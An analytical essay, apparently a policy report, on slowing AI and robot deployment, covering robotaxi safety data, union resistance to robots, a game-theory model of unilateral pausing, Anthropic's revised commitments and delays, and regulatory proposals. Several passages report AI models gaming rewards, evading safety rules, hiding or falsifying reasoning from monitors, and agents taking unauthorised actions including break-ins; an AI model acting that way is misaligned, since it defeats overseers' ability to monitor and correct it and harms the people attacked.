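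Later data suggest that Waymo's cars are well past RAND's 10% mark. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team from Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The exact percentage is uncertain because serious crashes are rare, and Waymo benefits from the result. Still, if the true figure is close to 85%, the cars would pass even the 75% test in the places where they already drive, and safety in ordinary conditions would be a poor reason to hold them back there.

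The evidence is much thinner on deaths, which are what RAND counted. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of getting through N miles without any death is

e^(−1.2N / 100,000,000)

which falls to 5% only at about 250 million miles. So a fleet of cars would have to cover about 250 million miles with no deaths before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than human drivers by this measure. In December 2025 Waymo reported just over 100 million.

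Crash statistics also leave out the harm in the San Francisco blackout. If a fire spreads because a stopped robotaxi blocks a fire truck, the victims won't appear in collision data. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found fewer serious crashes, by Waymo's figures, but new work for emergency services. A city can respond to both by letting the cars operate on ordinary days and requiring them to leave the road in an emergency. That would still save most of the lives RAND hoped to save, provided the company can clear its cars in time.

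### The governance lag argument

Shaoshan Liu, who studies robotics and policy in Shenzhen, argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) that the main danger from "embodied AI", meaning AI in machines that move and act, is that public institutions respond more slowly than the technology is deployed. Liu is mainly concerned with the gradual changes robots make to people's work, which may go unnoticed for years, whereas a stalled robotaxi attracts attention within minutes.

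Liu divides the gap into three parts. Observational lag is the time before anyone can reliably see where the robots are and what they have done to people's work. Institutional lag runs from that point until an authority acts, such as by opening a formal review or paying for retraining. A public statement or a preliminary consultation doesn't count. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers or regions that need it.

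The case for a long observational lag is convincing. In a warehouse, robots may take over moving goods while people continue to pick and pack them. Employment figures don't change because everyone still has a job, but people may be working fewer hours or at a pace set by a machine. Robot statistics don't capture these changes either. Factories worldwide had 177 robots for every 10,000 workers in 2024, but that figure doesn't show which tasks the robots had taken over.

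Liu also expects new robots to spread faster than old ones. Engineers used to build most factory robots for one job, but many future robots may share a general AI model, so an improvement made for one could reach all the others. Liu acknowledges that the evidence for this is weak. Such robots are mostly in research or early trials, and each site still has to pay for them, certify their safety and redesign its work around them. Liu's installation figures are for conventional robots.

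Calling governance lag the "biggest" risk is also a little misleading. Liu claims that slow institutions make every other harm worse, including job losses and accidents, not that the lag will do more harm than job losses. The claim seems right, but it makes the lag a cause of those harms, so ranking it against them does little to help a government decide where to spend its money. A labour ministry, for example, would still have to find out which workers were in trouble.

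The robotaxi cases show that Liu's measure of institutional lag can be hard to apply. A California regulator questioned Waymo before an administrative judge in early January, about two weeks after the blackout. If that counts as a formal review, the lag was very short. Yet Pho (2026) reports in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* that seven months after the blackout, the mayor was still asking for new standards and a member of Congress was only proposing federal ones. China's freeze came within weeks and clearly counts as action, but the public still doesn't know what went wrong. A measure of lag should therefore include the time until somebody has fixed the problem and shown the evidence.

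To shorten the lags, Liu would require large users of robots to report regularly on what the robots do and how people's hours change. Crossing a set threshold would trigger a response, such as advance notice to workers, retraining that the employer helps to pay for, or special funds for the region. In one example, a review begins when robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%.

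Automatic triggers are a good idea because officials don't have to argue each time about whether to act. But this one would miss a slow change. If robot hours rose by 19% a year and workers' hours fell by 9% a year, neither would cross its threshold, but after three years robot hours would be up 69% and workers' hours down 25%. Measuring the change from a fixed starting year would catch it. Liu presents the thresholds only as illustrations and suggests lighter duties for small experiments.

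Liu aims to prepare institutions without blocking deployment. This makes the proposals easier for companies to accept, but nothing slows the robots if the retraining scheme is late. A stronger version would let a company add robots only as fast as the promised retraining places opened.

### Workers who set the pace

On 22 January 2026, weeks after Hyundai showed its Atlas robot in Las Vegas, the union representing its Korean workers declared that no robot could enter the production floor without an agreement between workers and managers. The union acted long before any statistics could have shown a need to. Lee (2026) reports the union's reasoning in *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*. Running one position around the clock takes three workers, who together cost about 300 million won ($204,000) a year, while a robot needs only maintenance after the company buys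 it.

An Atlas robot costs about 200 million won, plus 14 million won a year for maintenance, according to industry estimates in The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor’s humanoid push meets labor wall*. If one robot could replace three workers, it would pay for itself in a little over eight months. Even if Atlas worked at half the workers' speed and Hyundai needed two robots to replace them, the robots would pay for themselves in about a year and a half. These figures assume that Atlas can do the work, which is uncertain. A robotics researcher quoted by the Herald expects it to need at least four or five years to become useful in a factory, and an engineering professor thinks that replacing skilled workers on a large scale will probably take decades.

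In June, 92% of the Hyundai workers who voted supported authorising a strike, according to Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*. From 13 to 15 July, each shift stopped work two hours early. Robots were one issue, but the union also wanted higher pay and a retirement age of 65 instead of 60. Hyundai said that the strike concerned pay and conditions and that the first robots would go only to the American plant, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*.

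One of the pay demands was closely tied to robots. The union asked for fixed monthly salaries for some workers whose pay now depends on their hours. According to Huxiu, it feared that robots would reduce overtime before they eliminated any jobs. Liu worries about this hidden change in hours, and the workers noticed the risk without official data.

The union wants the right to negotiate before robots arrive, and guarantees on jobs, wages and transfers, but not a permanent ban. Its demands would delay deployment until a named group is ready, with conditions that both sides can check. However, the union has power only at the factories where its members work. Hyundai is starting in Georgia, where it faces no union resistance, and the professor quoted in the Herald says that companies often use overseas plants as testing grounds. By the time Atlas reaches Korea, Hyundai may have years of evidence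 that it works. The union also fiercely opposed Hyundai's "smart factory" technology when it arrived in 2014, and Hyundai now uses that technology throughout the company.

American dockworkers have a stronger position. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents them on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024 and ratified a new six-year contract in February 2025. The contract raises wages by about 62% and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Employers may introduce machines that automate part of the work only under terms that protect union jobs. The same contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, so a shipping company can't avoid it by moving to another port on those coasts.

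The contract expires in September 2030, when both sides can reconsider the restrictions. This makes the restrictions somewhat like the fading tax that some economists recommend, although they are not guaranteed to loosen. Neither side represented the importers and consumers who would gain from cheaper ports, or the people who might have worked there in future.

Governments have also occasionally slowed robots to protect jobs. Wuhan residents protested against Baidu's robotaxis in 2024 because they feared for taxi drivers' livelihoods. The Straits Times reports that Chinese regulators froze approvals late that year to calm residents and resumed them a few months later. Unlike the 2026 freeze, this one had nothing to do with a fault in the cars. The delay may only have postponed the problem, since the newspaper mentions no help for the drivers while approvals were frozen.

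None of these accounts describes a robot maker that held back a working product because it feared job losses. Chea (2026), in *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant*, describes companies moving ahead. Tesla, which has no company-wide union, was already testing its Optimus robot in a Texas factory and planned a production line for a million robots a year. A Figure AI robot had spent 11 months in a BMW plant in South Carolina, and Mercedes-Benz was testing another robot in Hungary. A maker that paused to protect factory workers would have to explain to its investors why competitors were supplying the robots instead.

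## Whether a developer will slow down alone

Suppose three developers sell similar products. A month of deployment does 20 units of social harm, a third of it from each developer, and any developer that waits a month loses 5 units of profit. If one waits alone, some of its customers buy from the other two, so it prevents only 4 units of harm. Even a developer that counted all the social harm as its own loss would go ahead, because waiting would lose it 5 units of profit and prevent only 4 units of harm. If all three waited, they would lose 15 units of profit in total and prevent 20 units of harm.

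Each developer's product does about 6.7 units of harm. When one developer waits, extra sales by its rivals replace about 2.7 of those units, or 40%. The table assumes this share stays at 40% when two developers wait.

| Developers waiting | Harm prevented | Profit they give up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Two | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| All three | 20 | 15 | +5 |

If two developers are already waiting, the third prevents another 12 units of harm by joining them, more than the 5 it loses. So a developer that cared about all the harm would refuse to wait alone but would wait if the others did. One that cared only about profit would never wait, and would do best while its rivals waited, since it could take their customers. Until the others wait, outsiders can't tell the two apart, because both go ahead and both can say they would wait if everyone else did.

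### What can make waiting alone worthwhile

Waiting prevents more harm when a developer has a lead over its rivals, because customers cannot switch to a comparable product. A month's wait then prevents all 6.7 units of harm, for a loss of 5. But a developer that is two months ahead can do this for only two months. In the third month, waiting again prevents only 4 units.

Leading AI developers seem to have only short leads over their rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the top US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. It is also unclear which rivals are close. In the forum debate *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one argument for not counting Elon Musk's company xAI as a close rival is that a developer near the front would be unlikely to sell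 much of its computing power to Anthropic.

Waiting can also improve a developer's reputation. In the example, a gain in reputation worth slightly more than 1 unit would persuade a developer that counts all the harm to wait, while a developer that counts none of it would need a gain of more than 5. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how such gains could arise through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but losing recruits does hurt rivals, because skilled researchers are scarce.

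Concern for its reputation can slow a developer only if people find out what it does. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause some of their work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In one version, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. But the public may hear about a failure late. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May.

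Liability can give even a developer that cares only about profit a reason to wait. If courts made each developer pay for all the harm its own product did, waiting would save it 6.7 units in damages and cost it 5 in profit, whether or not its customers went elsewhere. All three developers would face the same damages and lost profit, so all three would wait without any agreement. Courts would have to make them pay for at least about three quarters of the harm, because otherwise the damages would be less than the lost profit.

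This argument for liability is strong when a product is unsafe but much weaker when society is not ready, because a packer who loses a job to a robot that works properly usually has no claim against the robot's maker.

Researchers who would resign over an early launch can also give a developer a reason to wait. The developer that counts all the harm will wait if replacing them would cost it more than 1 unit. But researchers who resign may join a rival that isn't waiting, which weakens the effect on the industry as a whole.

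### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic has made the best-known promises to wait, and has changed them several times. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company would not release a model that was too risky until the safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered levels and promised to define the fourth by the time a model reached the third.

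In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of protection because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the policy by then gave broad thresholds for the fourth level but lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and said an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The main list of revisions did not mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy linked from it did.

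Anthropic released the model with the third level of safeguards in place. The promise it dropped was about preparing for the next level. Still, the episode showed that Anthropic could change its commitments through its own procedure. The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up for oversight.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, went further and dropped the pledge to pause. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic had promised to stop training models that crossed specific danger thresholds. It replaced that promise with commitments to put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and explain how it was handling risks. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong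 protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

That claim goes further than the three-developer example supports. In the example, waiting alone does some good, though not enough to justify the cost. It would do harm only if the products that customers switch to were considerably worse. If they did three times as much harm, rivals would add 8 units while the waiting developer removed 6.7, leaving society 1.3 units worse off. Some rivals' products could be that much worse, but any developer can say so about the others, and all of them have a financial reason to believe it.

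A better defence of the change is that a company that binds itself years ahead may find it has promised the wrong thing, and the first policy came out when models could do far less. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing, so abandoning it because they are not removes most of its value. Obsolete reports that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company said in February 2024 that voluntary commitments would work until companies came close to human-level AI and competition overrode them.

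In June 2026 Anthropic's statement *When AI builds itself*, which its co-founder Jack Clark helped to write, supported a slowdown only if every rival did the same. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such a deal is hard to keep because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

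The critic at techtrenches.dev called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. He is probably right about the practical effect. But a sincere developer in the example would make the same offer, so the wording doesn't show whether Anthropic means it. It would be better evidence if Anthropic helped build ways to check that others have stopped, or gave something up before they did.

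Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) raises suspicions about the context of Anthropic's statement, which came two days after an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of some frontier models before release. The article describes the growing ties between AI developers, security agencies and international rivalry as potentially troublesome.

Anthropic paused some work that summer without waiting for every rival to do the same. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its models had taken unauthorised actions. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized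 actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. In February, Anthropic had abandoned its promise to pause. It paused anyway a few months later, although it was responding to failures of its own products.

### The decisions of November 2026

Anthropic announced a broader set of delays on 30 November 2026, in Amodei's second essay on pacing. The largest delay affects pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text.

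| Step | What it slows | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining the next model in January instead of November | Development | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress |
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Deployment to the public | Anthropic's systems for detecting misuse are good enough |
| Limit the use of one frontier model by employees | Deployment inside the company | Further testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
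| Keep each new frontier model out of research on more capable successors | Development | 14 days pass |

Some coverage confused the release pause with the pretraining pause, which is the one that lasts six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) begins with a six-week delay to a release, but the passage quoted from the essay gives no length for the release pause. A company can therefore hold back its products for much longer or much less than six weeks without breaking its commitment.

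Anthropic says it delayed pretraining to have more time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company used the time to move dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring, with well over 100 due to move in total. It also set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights, replaced some outside software with its own, and reviewed the data it would use for training. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

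So Anthropic, at least, knew how to use the extra time. But the figure of 18,000 does not show how many of the issues were serious or how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway.

Anthropic's products kept improving that autumn despite the release pause, and customers could buy new models while the company held back the next one. Scripps News notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced lines. According to techtrenches.dev, Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November.

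The 14-day rule is meant to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next. If a new model makes research 20% faster than its predecessor, researchers who go without it for 14 days lose a little over two days of progress. They would lose 15 days of progress over a 90-day wait, the longest that Amodei wants the law to require. The effect is small unless each new model is a very large improvement on the last. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei regards the rule as a small first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

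Amodei argues for slowing down without stopping. He thinks a full stop is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He also admits a tension in his strategy. A leading company has more influence on the others, but by staying ahead it speeds up the whole field. This limits how long Anthropic can wait, because if it lost its lead, it would also lose some of the influence that was supposed to make the delay worthwhile.

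### What the delay cost

Anthropic had already disclosed the pretraining delay in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The prospectus, published on 26 October, said the delay lasted more than a month and was meant to strengthen protection against model theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that it also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. Directors must weigh the company's public-benefit purpose and the people it affects alongside shareholders' interests, which the prospectus says could reduce the value of the shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

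A developer that delays new models alone risks losing revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If the same share applied to the third quarter's revenue of about $17 billion, those models brought in roughly $1 billion a week. A six-week delay would cost much less than $6 billion, because most customers would presumably keep paying for existing models. But a company that depends this heavily on new models can't postpone them for long.

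In its prospectus, Anthropic shows little willingness to do more alone. Zvi's close reading of the document, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would leave the rest of pacing to the industry as a whole. He also takes recursive self-improvement to be its core business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't pursue that plan. The 14-day rule, announced a month later, goes slightly further than Zvi's reading suggests but doesn't change the business plan.

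Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day of the essay, to close at $106.45, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). The company had gone public at $83 a share on 19 November, and the price had fallen as low as $73.85 on 25 November. It reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

At most, the share price suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage. They may have thought that Anthropic could easily absorb a six-week delay, or that six weeks would change very little. The price does not show that investors reward delay, because the pretraining delay, which was much of the news, had been public for five weeks, and there were other reasons to buy the shares that day. MSCI, which compiles stock market indices, was adding Anthropic to its global ones at the close of trading, which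 forced funds that track them to buy the shares. Traders were also speculating that November's revenue had beaten expectations.

Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, the last being Gemini 4 Neon, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes others' reporting. Google says Neon ranks first on one index of coding agents. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before Neon. If one developer delayed, a business customer who wanted a new coding model in late November could still buy one from a rival. In the three-developer example, this is how harm from rivals' models replaces the harm that one developer avoids by waiting. Both launches preceded Amodei's essay, so they don't show that his example failed to persuade anyone.

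### Whether outsiders can check the delay

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, as techtrenches.dev points out, and outsiders are unlikely to see when it begins. Anthropic's own statements are the only public evidence for both the plan and the change. If a company announced a delay to work that was already running late, outsiders could not tell that from the announcement.

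The critic accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is good evidence that a delay took place. It is weaker evidence about whether security was the only reason and how long the delay lasted, since "more than a month" could describe many schedules.

The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Safety and security research is exempt, and much of that work overlaps with research that makes models more capable. Teaching a model to report its own mistakes, for example, could make it both safer and more useful. Anthropic decides for itself which projects are exempt. The critic found no commitment in the essay to have anyone check compliance with the rule or to publish a record of how researchers used the new model.

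Amodei has conceded that there is a problem with relying on a company's own reports. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his remark in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In the second essay he also says that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Anthropic could fix much of this with little effort. It could give its planned training dates to an outside body before any delay, and that body could later confirm which dates had moved. The evaluators who now work inside the company would be well suited to this check. They could also sample the computing jobs that used a new model during its first 14 days. Anthropic would not have to publish its schedule, so rivals would learn nothing useful.

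### What employees and researchers want

Some of the strongest support for slowing down comes from inside the companies. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

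The sources fear losing control of AI models. Models trained by trial and error get better at winning rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safety rules. Monitors have relied on models' written reasoning, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to deceive them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

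Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to the pretraining delay. Employees who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the article can't show how common these views are. But these employees know the unreleased models far better than outsiders do.

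Employees have mostly directed their public pressure at governments. More than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter calling on the United States to help pace the technology, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. Staff who thought a lone pause would work might have demanded one from their own employer. The signers may see the problem as it appears in the three-developer example, but appealing to the government also lets them avoid a conflict with their managers.

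AI researchers more broadly were less united in a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The 2,778 respondents, who had published at leading AI conferences, disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The survey is old for this field and came well before the security incidents of 2026. It also covered a much wider group than the staff of frontier companies, so it doesn't contradict the letter, but it suggests that the signatories may not speak for the whole profession.

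### Why readiness rarely delays a product

All four of Anthropic's November steps are based on safety concerns. They end when the company has improved its security or misuse detection, when it has tested a model further, or when two weeks have passed. None depends on whether a court, a benefit office or a hospital's security team can cope with the result. Such institutions gain only a little time as a by-product. In 2020, US states took more than six weeks on average just to start paying one emergency unemployment benefit.

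The June statement had come closer to an argument about readiness. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm* reports Anthropic's view that technical progress is not enough if governments and institutions are unprepared, and that a pause would give policymakers as well as researchers time to decide how to handle more advanced systems. But the June offer to pause depended on every rival joining. When Anthropic acted alone in November, it was responding to problems it could largely deal with itself.

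OpenAI once had an AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how well OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for highly capable AI. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left, and moved the other members elsewhere in the company. Brundage wrote at the time that no frontier laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready, and that the world was not ready either. OpenAI has since studied parts of the problem, including in its 2025 paper on preparing the workforce, but closing the team removed a group whose main job was to ask whether the outside world could keep up with AI.

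Most of the pressures that can lead a developer to wait alone are weaker when the product works. Liability rarely covers jobs lost to a working machine. The employees who spoke to Mills were afraid of models that deceive people, and job losses are less likely to make an AI researcher resign. A good reputation with displaced workers may also win few sales, because the customers are often the employers who want to replace them. A lead over rivals still helps, because nobody else can supply the product while the developer waits. But a lead of a few months would run out well before a government could set up new training courses.

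## How competitors and governments can slow down together

A developer that will wait only if its rivals do needs more than their promise to wait. The developers have to agree on what event starts the slowdown and on a limit that an outsider could measure, such as a number of robots or a test score. They need a way to check on one another and a legal right to make the agreement. They also have to agree on what ends the slowdown. Otherwise, the first company to lose patience ends it for everyone, or the limit stays in force long after the reason for it has gone.

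Checking matters more when cheating pays well. Suppose a company that secretly breaks an agreement gains $1 billion a month, and inspectors have a 25% chance of catching it in any given month. On average it cheats for four months and gains $4 billion, so a fine smaller than that won't deter it. The rule is

penalty needed = monthly gain from cheating / monthly chance of getting caught

If inspectors caught a breach half the time, the necessary penalty would fall to $2 billion. Inspection helps somewhat even without a penalty, because the other companies can resume work as soon as they learn of the breach.

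### The pause in flu research

Rival flu researchers have already tried a joint pause. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In December a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in both journals that they would stop such work for 60 days.

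The researchers paused only the experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and any use of the live viruses that already did. They kept studying the strains that appeared in nature, because those still threatened people.

Sixty days was too short to write rules. In February the World Health Organization gathered experts in Geneva, who favoured publishing both papers in full but wanted the pause to continue while authorities reviewed laboratory safety. In March the US government issued a policy on reviewing dangerous research, and in July the World Health Organization published safety guidance for laboratories. At the end of the year, American health officials were still deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund.

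On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers ended the pause, but only in countries that had decided on their safety conditions. They said that laboratories in the United States, or with American funding elsewhere, should keep waiting. The US Department of Health and Human Services published its funding rules the next month. The length of the delay in each country therefore depended on how fast public institutions set the rules.

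AI companies would find it harder to pause together than flu researchers did. Only a few laboratories could do the flu experiments. They had no customers to lose, and many relied on public grants. Nobody inspected them, but a researcher who cheated would have gained little, since scientists get credit for results only when they publish them. But an AI company can profit from a model without telling anyone how or when it trained the model.

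The pause also did not settle the underlying argument. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments on flu and two other viruses, and it did not lift that restriction until December 2017.

### The proposals of 2026

The AI workers who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter asked governments to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, interprets this as controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. The group's long-term plan began with an international agreement, but the group now thinks starting with domestic rules may be better. The letter's request leaves others to work out what would trigger the controls, what limit they would set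 and when they would end.

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said the plan was urgent because of the break-in at Hugging Face and because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by increasingly helping to build its own successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one behind the break-in, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though he gave no calculation for this.

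In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess a new model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. In June Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, and he now wants regulators to be able to block training and internal use too.

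The most specific part of Amodei's outline is a waiting period intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement and those successors do the same. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Safety work could continue throughout, and this rule would also allow sales. Anthropic's own 14-day version works the same way.

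"Much more capable" needs a definition. A company could train five models in a row, each 10% better than the last on some agreed measure, and end up with a 61% improvement without waiting. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

Amodei would also let an agency block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he hasn't proposed any thresholds.

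In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this proposal. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes their plan for limits that rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow.

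On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Altman says the companies also agreed under the accord to set safety standards, and he would like them to discuss Pachocki's measure as part of that work.

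| | Staff letter | Amodei's law | OpenAI's common limits | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Still to be developed | A much more capable model, or one above a threshold | A model reaching an agreed score | None |
| Limit | Still to be developed | 60 to 90 days before the model helps build its successor; no training or release above a threshold without matching safety | No further progress past the score, which nobody has set | Standards that companies have yet to write |
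| Who checks | Still to be developed | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified | An external auditor |
| Legal basis | A request to governments | A statute | An agreement between companies | A voluntary promise |
| What ends it | Not specified | The wait expires, or safety catches up | Monitoring reaches an agreed milestone | Not specified |
| What it slows | Development | Development and deployment | Development | Neither directly |
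| Who outside the industry judges readiness | Nobody yet | An agency judges safety, but not whether courts or job centres could cope | Nobody | Nobody |

Amodei's outline is the broadest, but it depends on Congress. The waiting period would do little for warehouse packers, because the company could sell the new model to warehouses from the first day. It might help security teams more if it slowed the arrival of the next model.

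### Perplexity as a speed limit

Pachocki wants to base the common limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A good model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. If it gives the N actual tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

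log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that gives three actual tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a log-perplexity of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

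OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexities below. The perplexities assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Converse fluently |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Reason usefully in steps |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

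Perplexity has remained useful for longer than other measures. Most of the tests researchers used on GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, so a limit based on them would soon have become useless. A perplexity limit also has an advantage over a cap on computing power, which would miss gains from using computers more efficiently. One evaluator, speaking for himself, noted that much of the recent speed-up comes from such gains.

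But perplexity covers only pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, makes models far more capable without changing their perplexity. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Apart from one unusually large model, most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. A limit based on perplexity alone would barely have affected that progress. If companies adopted one now, they would have a strong incentive to stop pretraining just short of the limit and put their effort into the later stages.

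Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 400-character passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 80 (the sum in the formula before dividing by N). One model divides the passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.80, while the other divides it into 80 tokens and scores 1.00, which looks much worse. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives both models 0.20.

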